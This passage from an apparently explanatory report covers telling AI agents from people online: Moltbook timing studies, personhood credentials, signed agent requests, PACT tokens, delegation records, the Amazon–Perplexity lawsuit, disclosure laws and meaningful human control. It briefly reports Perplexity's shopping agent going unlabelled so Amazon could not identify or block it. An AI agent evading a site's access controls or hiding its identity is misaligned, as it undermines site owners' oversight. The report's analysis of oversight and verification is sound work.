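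Network evidence concerns who interacts with whom. Li drew a link from one Moltbook agent to another whenever the first commented on the second's post, and found that only about 1% of these links ran in both directions, compared with the 20% to 30% Li gives for typical human social networks. Moltbook was only days old, and about 86% of first contacts between agents began when one responded to a stranger's new post, so some of this difference may come from the site's design. The comparison describes a whole population, so it would be unfair to call one user a bot because nobody they wrote to replied.

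### Looking for people on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a forum meant for AI agents, the task is to detect people rather than agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got past the forum's check for agents and used the forum to send spam. Li's timing score rises as an account's posting becomes less regular, and Li treats a score above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

Regular gaps are better evidence of automation than irregular gaps are of human influence. *Autoreflection* points out that an agent may post off schedule because another account mentioned it, because a failed request was retried, or because its owner's laptop was off. An agent that posts every four hours has a score of 0. If the laptop is off for a day, the agent's gaps might be 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, with a mean of 8, a standard deviation of 8.9 and a score of 1.1. Li's rule would then classify the agent as human-influenced,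 although nobody had told it what to post. Moltbook's own 44-hour shutdown would have had the same effect on many regular agents if the calculation included that gap.

*Form Without Function* (2026), a second timing study, interprets irregular gaps in the opposite way. It examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data. Of these, 99 had irregular gaps, with scores well above 0.7, but their median gap was under four minutes. It treats this as strong evidence of automation, since people couldn't sustain that pace. It counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, software that reacts to events can be both very fast and irregular, so a score based on regularity alone would miss it.

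The shutdown, Li's main check on the method, also supports the method less than it first appears to. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, and explains that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But elsewhere Li explains the rise in autonomous agents' share to 47.9% over the first few days by saying that they needed no reconnection and resumed before human operators did. These explanations contradict each other, though the figures could both be correct. The timing scores also had no significant association with promotional wording or with the profiles of the accounts' owners, two other possible signs of human involvement.

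*When Agents Talk* notes that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even a correct label of "autonomous" applies only to the moment of posting.

### Honest agents and abusive bots

At the housing office, an agent that applies for one disabled tenant and a bot that submits hundreds of false applications may use the same browser, fill in the fields at the same speed and fail the same typing test. Thubron (2026) makes the general point in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* that agents now fill in forms for real users, which older defences against obvious abuse weren't built to handle. More accurate detection wouldn't solve this, because a perfect detector of automation would flag both the agent and the bot.

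The name a visitor gives doesn't reliably identify it either. The bot-detection company DataDome (2026) says that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly to websites, so a missing name is poor evidence of abuse. According to the security firm HUMAN, as reported by PPC Land, many requests made in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots came from impostors. Signed agent traffic and personhood credentials are attempts to replace such claims with proof. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026) stresses that they address separate problems, since proof that a person is present doesn't establish what an agent may do when nobody is there.

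The office can avoid much of the problem by narrowing what it tries to prevent. It could allow one open application per household and check this against the identity documents it already requires. It could let applicants declare without penalty that an agent is filling in the form. If an application then gets a low risk score, the office could ask the applicant to confirm it by phone, by post or in person, whichever they can manage, and keep the application's original date while it waits for the reply.

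## Credentials for people and for the agents that act for them

Detectors, risk scores and account histories estimate what happened, and behavioural signals such as typing rhythm will get weaker as agents become better at imitating people. A credential instead lets visitors prove that they hold a particular secret key, by presenting a digital signature that only the key's holder could have made. The site checks the signature with a calculation that almost never gives a wrong answer. Errors still occur when an issuer decides who gets a credential, or when the holder lets someone else use it.

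### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets its holder show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 couldn't appear in person or forge modern cryptographic signatures. AI might eventually get better at breaking cryptography, so an issuer needs a way to replace its cryptographic algorithms.

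The design requires an issuer to give each person at most one credential. It also requires that nobody can use the credential to connect a person's activity on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

Before issuing a credential, the issuer checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't enrolled before. The evidence has to depend on a physical event, past or present. A passport works because its holder once went through the steps needed to get one. The issuer should store as little as possible beyond what it needs to refuse a second enrolment.

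Adler and colleagues leave the exact cryptography open. In one common design, the holder's phone keeps a secret number and combines it with the name of each site the holder visits:

code = H(secret, site name)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the code to the secret. A person always gets the same code at the same site, so the site can refuse a second account. A different site name gives an unrelated code, which prevents two sites from matching their users. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code came from some secret on the issuer's list without revealing which one. The issuer doesn't learn that anyone used the credential.

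Suppose the housing office wants its tenants' anonymous views on repairs but fears that someone will flood the survey. It could itself issue one credential to each tenant. A tenant who answered twice would produce the same code both times, so the office could drop one answer without learning whose it was. The credential is less useful for housing applications, where the office has to know who the applicant is anyway.

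People lose phones, and thieves steal them, so the issuer also has to cancel and replace credentials. Adler and colleagues point out that easy replacement makes a stolen credential less valuable, but if it is too easy, one person can collect several. Expiry dates limit how long a stolen credential works. If credentials last a year and theft is equally likely at any time, a thief gets six months' use on average. Making them expire monthly cuts this to about two weeks, but every honest holder then has to renew 12 times a year instead of once.

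A site can also block a code without the issuer's help. This stops someone suspended for abuse from opening a new account with the same credential. It also shuts out a person who broke a rule by accident, so the site needs an appeal process.

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls who counts as a person online. However, having several issuers loosens the limit on how many credentials each person can hold. If the housing office accepted credentials from four issuers, one tenant could answer the survey four times, and 10,000 answers might come from as few as 2,500 people.

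### Government identity, biometrics and vouching

An issuer can establish that someone is a distinct person by using government documents, biometrics, or statements from people who know them.

| Method | Coverage | Privacy | Cost | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | Wide where most people have documents | The issuer knows the holder's legal identity at enrolment | Low if it reuses existing documents | The state, which can refuse or withdraw documents |
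| Biometrics | Anyone who can reach a scanner | The issuer handles data that people can't change | High, because of scanners and staff | Whoever controls the scanners and the matching software |
| Vouching | People who know existing members | The system may reveal who knows whom | Little money, but members' time | Early and well-connected members |

Government identity is the easiest starting point for these credentials. Adler and colleagues report that British Columbia already issues a similar one. But they cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents, which would make their posts look less trustworthy than everyone else's.

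The largest biometric system is World ID, from the project formerly called Worldcoin. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and software converts the pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of people already enrolled. This comparison gets harder as the system grows. If two different people's codes match with probability f, and N people have already enrolled, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is:

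1 − (1 − f)^N

If f were one in a billion, the system would wrongly refuse 0.6% of newcomers once 6 million people had enrolled, and 5.8% once 60 million had. A worldwide system therefore needs a far lower error rate than one for a single city.

According to Adler and colleagues, Worldcoin announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. The project counted about 17 million verified people by late 2025. That is a lot for a new form of identity, but only about one person in 500 worldwide, so few websites could require Worldcoin verification.

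Several authorities have restricted the project. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024. In January 2025, Brazil's agency barred it from paying people for iris scans, and in May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The Brazilian and Kenyan cases concerned payment in cryptocurrency, which can make consent doubtful when the people enrolling are poor. Adler and colleagues warn that a linked cryptocurrency complicates the relationship between issuer and holder. Several of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID. Their paper does not endorse any particular system.

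Vouching systems are much smaller. Proof of Humanity, in which existing members vouch for new ones, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Vouching can give a credential to someone without a passport, but a few dishonest members can vouch for people who don't exist. A newcomer to a city may also know nobody who can vouch for them. A public body would do better to accept government documents first and offer another route to people who have none.

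### Credentials that people lend, sell or hand to an agent

A valid proof doesn't show who is at the keyboard. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential verify many accounts. People would verify accounts with their own credentials and pass the accounts to AI systems, much as paid solvers already get bots past CAPTCHAs. A market for false accounts already exists, which one estimate valued at $4.8 million to $128.1 million for 2022.

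A limit on accounts per credential makes this trade less profitable, because an attacker needs another person's cooperation for each extra account. The limit hinders large attacks most and may do little against small ones. If people rented out their credentials for a hypothetical $20 each, the 52 false responses in Westwood's poll calculation would cost only $1,040.

Issuers can ask holders to prove from time to time that they still have the credential, for example with a new face scan. This makes lending a credential harder, but it takes up holders' time and gives the issuer more sensitive data. The privacy rules also prevent the issuer from seeing where anyone uses a credential, so it wouldn't notice abuse such as one credential verifying accounts on a hundred sites in an hour.

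The holder may also give the account to an agent after signing up. Adler and colleagues use the example of a dating app that bans agents from its verified accounts. The app would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, which is the kind of behavioural evidence that credentials were meant to replace. A personhood credential shows that a person exists behind an account but doesn't show that the person acted. If the operator of MJ Rathbun had held one, Scott Shambaugh would have known that a real person was responsible for the agent, but not whether that person had ordered the post.

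### People without a credential

Any credential requirement will exclude some people. Refugees may have no usable documents, older people may struggle with the app, and a change of name or citizenship can invalidate the record behind a credential. If 3% of the housing office's 10,000 applicants had no accepted credential, a strict rule would exclude 300 people, probably including many of those who most need a home.

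Adler and colleagues suggest that a credential is less likely to exclude people if it is optional and unlocks extra features rather than the basic service. But a voluntary credential can still disadvantage people without one, because others may start to treat unverified accounts as fake. As with CAPTCHAs, the office needs another route for people without the credential, and it should be as fast as the online one. Attackers would try this route too, so staff would still have to check identity there, which would be easier for 300 people than for 10,000.

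### Signed requests from agents

Agents need a different kind of proof because a website may want to know which company's software is visiting. Names alone are easy to copy. Web Bot Auth is an effort to replace the name with a signature, and in its usual form it works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes the matching public key at a known address on its own website.
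2. For each request, the agent's software signs a few details, including the name of the site it is visiting and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The request carries the signature and a pointer to the published key.
4. The site fetches the key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the times. If they are valid, the site applies whatever rule it has for that operator.

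Including the site's name stops someone from reusing a copied signature at another site, and a short expiry limits its reuse at the same site. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the operator's private key, but not that the operator is honest. Staufer and colleagues found that hardly any agents sign their requests, so an unsigned request currently proves very little.

Signing requests is harder for a company when its agent runs on the user's own computer. If the company put its private key inside the program, any user could extract the key and sign as the company. The company could have its servers sign each request instead, but then it would learn more about which sites its users visit.

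A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is trying to standardise the method. Its charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, covers search and AI-training crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, and AI agents that act for users. It puts the following out of scope:

- authenticating the end user of an agent
- authenticating access to content that isn't meant for people, such as programming interfaces and links between agents
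- protocols other than HTTP, the one that websites use
- authentication without cryptography
- a standard vocabulary for what bots intend to do
- tracking bots or giving them reputations
- ways to tell bots that don't take part from people

The omission of the end user matters most for the housing office, because a valid signature could show that a particular company's agent submitted an application, but not which applicant had told it to. The last exclusion also means that a bot can avoid the system by not signing, and the office would need its other checks to find it.

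The IETF approved the charter on 23 October 2025 and planned to send the main specifications for approval by April 2026, with operational guidance to follow in August. The work started slowly. The group had no clear view of its scope at its first meeting, according to the IETF slides *WebBotAuth Charter*, and there was still disagreement about it in April, according to a draft on use cases (IETF, 2026). Websites can already use early versions of the method, but they may have to change their software when the standard is final.

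### PACT and anonymous tokens

Many people who protect their privacy online look like bots to websites. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, people who browse in a private window or through a VPN, which hides their network address, face registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) is a proposal to let such visitors show that they are trustworthy without identifying themselves. Cloudflare announced it on 22 June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify.

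Anonymous tokens are possible because an issuer can sign something without seeing it. The simplest method is the blind signature. The browser chooses a token number, m, and disguises it by multiplying it by rᵉ, where r is random and e is the issuer's public key. The issuer signs the disguised number by raising it to its private key, d, and the browser then divides the result by r:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ / r = mᵈ

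All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number, n, and the issuer chooses e and d so that (rᵉ)ᵈ equals r. In a toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a browser with the token 5 and r = 2 sends the issuer 7 and gets back 28. The browser divides 28 by r to get the signature, 14. Any site can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise the token 5 or the signature 14 when the browser later uses them. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

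Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explores using tokens like these to limit the rate of agents' requests and block abuse without tracking users. An issuer might give each visitor 50 tokens a day, and a site might require one for each form. Applicants at the same library would then no longer share a limit based on the library's IP address.

According to TechSpot, the uses described in the PACT proposal include AI agents that run in a browser under a user's supervision. The system is also meant to work without excluding particular browsers or devices or revealing information about the user. It was not yet live when Search Engine Journal examined it in 2026, and Mozilla's technical account lists unsolved problems.

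rud.is' *PACT* (2026), a critical post on a personal blog, argues that the system would shut out legitimate visitors with no relationship to an issuer. These include Tor users, researchers who measure the internet, and archives. It also predicts "token farming", in which people or bots collect tokens to sell to abusers. Issuers could respond by giving tokens only to devices whose hardware vouches for their software. But in 2023 Google dropped a proposal of that kind, Web Environment Integrity, after critics objected that it would give a few companies control over which browsers people could use. PACT's goal of open access and its need to prevent farming therefore pull against each other, and how it resolves this will probably determine whether it is useful.

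A PACT token is also weaker evidence than a personhood credential. It shows that an issuer trusted a visitor, but the issuer need not check that the visitor is a person or that two visitors are different people.

### Records of delegation

A delegation record states whom an agent acts for and what it may do, information that Web Bot Auth leaves out. South's recommendation that credentials identify both the person and the agent builds on existing web standards. OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, already has an extension with separate fields for the user and the software acting for them.

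At the housing office, a useful record might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The applicant, as identified by the council's login system |
| Agent | The product, the company that runs it, and the agent's public key |
| May do | Fill in and submit one housing application |
| May not do | Withdraw the application, accept an offer or change contact details |
| Valid | 1 to 8 December 2026 |
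| Signature | Made by the council's login system after the applicant approved the list |

The office's software would check the signature, the dates, and a list of records that applicants had cancelled. It would then send the agent a random number to sign with its private key, so that someone who had copied the record couldn't use it. Finally, it would compare the requested action with the permitted ones, so an agent with this record could submit the form but couldn't turn down a flat.

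The office learns little from a record that sets no clear limits on the agent. "Handle my housing" would authorise almost anything, so the office couldn't use it to decide whether the applicant had wanted a particular action. Even with a narrow record, an agent might enter the wrong income on a form it was authorised to submit. The office should therefore show the applicant the completed form before relying on it, particularly for statements that could lead to a refusal or an accusation of fraud.

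Some sites need to know only that an agent has a real principal. Adler and colleagues suggest that a personhood credential could establish this, for example on an anonymous marketplace. If the agent cheated, the site could suspend the principal's credential without knowing who the principal was. The site could also see that several agents belonged to one person, which would expose a seller who used agents to bid up the price of their own goods.

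They also argue that a voluntary system could work. People with trustworthy agents would have good reason to verify them, so an unverified agent would start to look suspicious. This assumes that a site treats agents better once it knows what they are.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A lawsuit over shopping agents shows why that assumption can fail. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's requests. The assistant would have lost access if it had been labelled honestly, so the missing label didn't indicate that the user was untrustworthy.

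Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge said the question was close but granted a preliminary injunction, which would have barred the assistant from the store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Comet browser runs on the user's own machine and loads Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for what to do on the page. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers are not passive, because they direct the assistant inside a customer's account.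 The court replied that those servers never contact Amazon's, and that the user gains access with the assistant's help. It reasoned that the assistant couldn't be the one gaining access because the law concerns people, and the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. It limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Wilson Sonsini concludes that a court could treat an agent differently if its operator's own servers connect directly to a shop. Who legally made a customer's request could therefore depend on which computer sent it.

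Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued in the district court. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended lawsuit but allowed its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

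Users may have less protection than Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that in September Amazon said access by another agent, Meta's Muse, would breach the terms its customers had accepted. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that Amazon also raised a security concern, saying that Muse appeared to store customers' login details.

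A delegation record could address that concern by letting an agent buy something without holding the customer's password, but it wouldn't remove the commercial conflict. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, which more than 400 million customers used over the past year, and shoppers who send an outside agent may never see the advertisements that bring Amazon revenue. Mint reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse within weeks of its launch, and that over a quarter of its users had shopped with it. A shop that can reliably identify agents can use that ability to stop fraud, but also to keep out competitors. Agents are more likely to identify themselves if rules or contracts limit what sites may do with the information.

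### Laws on chatbot disclosure

Some laws require companies to make disclosures. These laws differ in which systems they cover and what triggers the duty. The American entries describe the laws as enacted.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems meant to interact directly with people | The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
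| California's bot law | Bots used to deceive people online in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote | The person using the bot must clearly disclose that it is a bot | 1 July 2019 |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Chatbots designed to meet users' social needs | The operator must give notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and must remind known minors at least every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
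| New York's AI companion law | Systems that simulate a continuing relationship with a user | The operator must give notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues | 5 November 2025 |

The EU duty is the broadest. People must get the information clearly and no later than their first interaction with the system. The test for "obvious" is what a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find obvious, so a company can't assume that a robotic name in small print is enough. The main exception is for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

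California's bot law is much narrower because it requires an intent to deceive people about a purchase or a vote. Because the University of Zurich's covert accounts on Change My View mostly argued about opinions, many of their comments would probably have fallen outside the law, even if the readers had been Californian.

These duties also don't reveal who an agent is acting for. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that American bot-disclosure bills would require people to reveal that they had used a bot, but not who they were. A housing officer who gets a call from an applicant's agent might be told that the caller is an AI system but not know whether the applicant asked it to call.

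If the housing office were in the EU and ran its own chatbot, the supplier would have to build in the notice, and the office could check for it by opening a new chat. It is less clear whether the duty covers an applicant's agent that only fills in a web form, because the agent deals with a website rather than directly with a person. The office can still request a delegation record from any applicant who declares an agent on the form.

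## What it takes for a human to hold the final decision

A delegation record can show that an applicant authorised an agent to apply. An officer's signature on a refusal also shows that someone had authority, but not whether that person used it. Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have argued about what people must know and be able to do before a weapon's attack counts as their decision. With some changes, their answers also apply to decisions made in a housing office.

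### Why control had to be "meaningful"

In March 2013 a British minister promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, pointed out that this promise ruled out little. Military guidance from 2011 said that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, provided its software had properly assessed the legal requirements. A minister could call even that "human control", because people would still have set some limits on the aircraft's mission. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude such minimal control.

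It also listed three requirements. The people responsible need information about the target area, the likely effects, and why the system suggested a particular target. A person has to take a positive action to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) applied this to the person "in the loop" who only presses a fire button on cue. It also examined weapons already in use, including sensor-fused weapons. A commander chooses an area, and the weapon strikes the first object there that matches a programmed pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, which a school bus might also match. The commander's control therefore depends on the area being small enough, and the time short enough, to know what else is there. A housing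 score has a similar weakness because it relies on recorded facts that only roughly indicate who needs a home.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, expanded the list to four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention
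- accountability to a certain standard

They apply these before, during and after an attack, so designers and buyers share the work with the commander.

The campaigners also specified that people should control each individual attack. Article 36 (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, warned that autonomous weapons could broaden the meaning of "attack". If a commander could approve a long operation across a whole region as one attack, a single judgement would cover many strikes that nobody had assessed. The housing office faces the same risk when an officer signs 50 refusals at once, because the officer may not have considered any of the 50 applicants. A checker should therefore treat each applicant's refusal as a separate decision.

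### Tracking and tracing

These lists don't explain why their items amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered an explanation based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process to include machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

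Tracking requires the system, which includes the people as well as the software, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a fact that matters had been different, the outcome should have changed accordingly. One image classifier failed this condition even though it correctly separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

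Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one meets both requirements.

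The responsible person does not have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

### A housing office that fails and one that passes

Suppose the council's policy gives priority to people who have fled violence at home and refuses people with no connection to the city. The supplier trained the score on past decisions. In those cases, people with gaps in their address history usually had no local connection, so the score treats a gap as a reason to refuse.

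In the failing office, a woman who left a violent partner and spent four months on friends' sofas gets a low score because of the gap in her address history. Under the policy, the reason for the gap should give her priority. The officer sees only the score and signs the refusal. Nothing she wrote in her letter could have changed the result, so the office fails the tracking condition, even if its decisions match the policy in most other cases. It also fails the tracing condition, because the supplier's engineers know about the address gaps but expect officers to catch the exceptions. The officers know they answer for refusals, but they believe the software has taken the letters into account.

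The office that passes can use the same flawed score. Its officer reads the letter before seeing the score, knows from training that the score misjudges address gaps, and can grant priority without anyone's permission. The office can therefore respond to the woman's reasons even though the score doesn't. The officer also understands the software's limits and the responsibility that comes with signing.

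A checker can test tracking by altering copies of old files. Some copies change a fact that should matter, such as the reason for a gap, and others change one that shouldn't, such as the applicant's name. The copies then go through the whole process, including review by officers who don't know which files are tests. If all 60 altered files get the right result, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%, by the 3/n rule. For tracing, the checker can separately ask the engineers, the manager and the officers what the score gets wrong and who answers for a bad refusal. At least one person should be able to answer both questions correctly and accept their own responsibility.

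The theory does not specify whose reasons count. An officer who thinks the policy is too harsh may disagree with one who supports it about whether the office responds to the right reasons, and no test on files can settle their disagreement.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that the tracking condition requires too much. A person who sets a thermostat controls the room's temperature, even though the thermostat can't detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs the room warmer. If the person forgets to adjust it, Wood considers that a failure of duty rather than a loss of control. This is reasonable for thermostats, but the stricter tracking condition suits the housing office better, because applicants write letters so that the contents can affect the result.

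### Approval, veto and monitoring

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) ranks five levels of control by how person and program divide the work. The table adds an equivalent for the housing office.

| Level | With a weapon | At the housing office | Sharkey's verdict on the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | An officer reads the file and decides | Ideal |
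| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Software lists doubtful cases and an officer chooses which to refuse | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Software recommends a refusal and an officer must sign it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Software sends the refusal at 5 p.m. unless an officer stops it | Unacceptable |
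| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks | Software refuses and sends the notice | Unacceptable |

Approval is level 3 and a veto is level 4. The level of monitoring depends on whether the monitor can intervene. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini reword level 4 as supervision by a person who can override the program and abort the attack. An officer who watches refusals on a screen and can stop them is at level 4, while one who can only watch is at level 5. A person at levels 1 to 3 is in the loop, and one at level 4 is on the loop. Level 5 matches a definition DiNapoli quotes of "out of the loop" weapons, which select targets and use force without any human input.

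The difference between approval and veto matters most when the officer runs out of time. Suppose the software recommends 210 refusals a day, and an officer with seven working hours needs 15 minutes to read each file. The officer can then read only 28. If the office requires approval, the other 182 applicants wait. If it relies on a veto, it refuses all 182 without anyone reading their files. A checker can find out which arrangement an office has by asking what happens when the officer does nothing.

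Sharkey rejects weapon systems in which a person only approves the computer's recommendation, because of automation bias. In an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, operators working this way became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. Even at level 2, a ranked list may tempt people to take the top item. When a person can only veto, the added time pressure leaves little chance to question the computer's choice.

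The housing office's ordinary procedure, in which an officer signs what the software recommends, would be unacceptable by this standard. But an officer usually has more time than a missile operator and can phone the applicant. Approving a recommendation after 15 minutes with the file is probably better than choosing from a ranked list after ten seconds. The level shows how much could go wrong, but the checker still has to find out how the officer works.

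Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that any single level for all weapons would be either too permissive or too strict. They make levels 1 and 2 the default, allow exceptions that states have agreed on in writing, and never allow level 5. Human approval could be enough for targets that people had identified in advance, and a veto could be enough for a system that defends a crewed ship from missiles. A housing office could write similar rules that require a person to read the full file whenever a refusal might leave someone on the street, but require only the chance to veto when the system removes duplicate applications.

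### Five conditions to check

Together, these authors support five conditions that a checker can ask about.

| Condition | Questions for the housing office | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the officer see the letter, the evidence and the reasons for the score? | Article 36, Roff and Moyes, Sharkey |
| Understanding | Can the officer say what the score measures and where it goes wrong? | Roff and Moyes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Amoroso and Tamburrini |
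| Time | How many minutes does each case get, and how many does it need? | Sharkey, Roff and Moyes |
| Power to refuse without penalty | Can the officer reject the score alone, and what happens to officers who often do? | Sharkey and Amoroso and Tamburrini on the power to stop an attack; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven on threats |
| Answerability | Who must explain a wrong refusal, and does that person know it? | Article 36, Roff and Moyes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |

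An officer may have the whole file open and still misunderstand it, for example by thinking the score reflects need when it mostly reflects address history. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require training on a system's limits and a design that shows operators the reasons for each suggestion. Roff and Moyes add that designers should plan for the people who will actually use the system, not for an ideal user in a laboratory.

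The words "without penalty" need some argument, because the weapons papers mainly concern whether an operator has the means to stop an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory in which a coercive threat can excuse a person, because someone under threat may see a strong reason to act differently and still be unable to follow it. A manager who marks officers down for every rejected recommendation puts milder pressure on them, but it also makes it harder for them to act on their own judgment. A checker should look for this pressure in targets, appraisals and the extra paperwork that a rejection requires.

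Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for missing another. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors had the power to reject a denial but spent almost no time considering each one. The company that turned down Mary Louis's rental application had time to read her references, but said it could not override the screening result. Article 36 likewise wants control to be sufficient in every area, not only on average.

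### Too vague, or too strict?

Nobody has established how much of each condition is sufficient. A common complaint, in the words of *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, is that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Article 36 replied in 2016 that critics who focused on the word "meaningful" had missed the point, because the word marks where governments still have to define the control they require, and "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until they did. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the ambiguity helped countries with different positions to start talking. Wood notes that the term used in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons is now "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

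This is a good defence of a phrase in a negotiation, but it doesn't help someone inspecting an office. Roff and Moyes accept that deciding where to draw the line is a political choice. The council therefore has to make that choice before the inspection, for example by setting a minimum reading time and naming the documents an officer must open. An inspector can then check the office against those rules, and critics can argue that the rules are too weak.

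Wood makes the opposite complaint, that a strict reading turns the requirement into a "ban in disguise". Requiring a person to directly control every attack would rule out missile defences that have to react without waiting for human approval, which armies have used for decades. Wood adds that it could even rule out a shell that splits into several warheads, if each strike counts as an attack.

Some campaigners were open about wanting a ban, and Article 36 had called for one in 2012. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as weapons that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so a rule that requires such control excludes them by definition. Wood's example of the shell is weaker, because Article 36 said in 2013 that one attack may include several targets. The missile defences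 are a real difficulty for any rule without exceptions, and the exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini propose are a sensible answer.

### Control through rules set in advance

Wood proposes that people can control a system through the limits they set before it starts. A weapon might recognise tanks but be unable to tell them from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, restrict it to a small area, and use it only at night, when farmers and builders are unlikely to be at work. No one supervises the weapon after launch, but the commander has already excluded most possible mistakes. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people write the rules, and the "firing loop", where a machine carries them out, and argues that control depends on the policy loop.

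Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a person close by in space or time, and they think changing a system's surroundings can help keep it under control. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might stay under control if the city gives it a separate lane. But they doubt that commanders can in practice understand everything current procedures expect them to assess. Article 36 maintained that setting some of a weapon's parameters isn't enough for control, and that control weakens as the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, because conditions change after the last human judgement.

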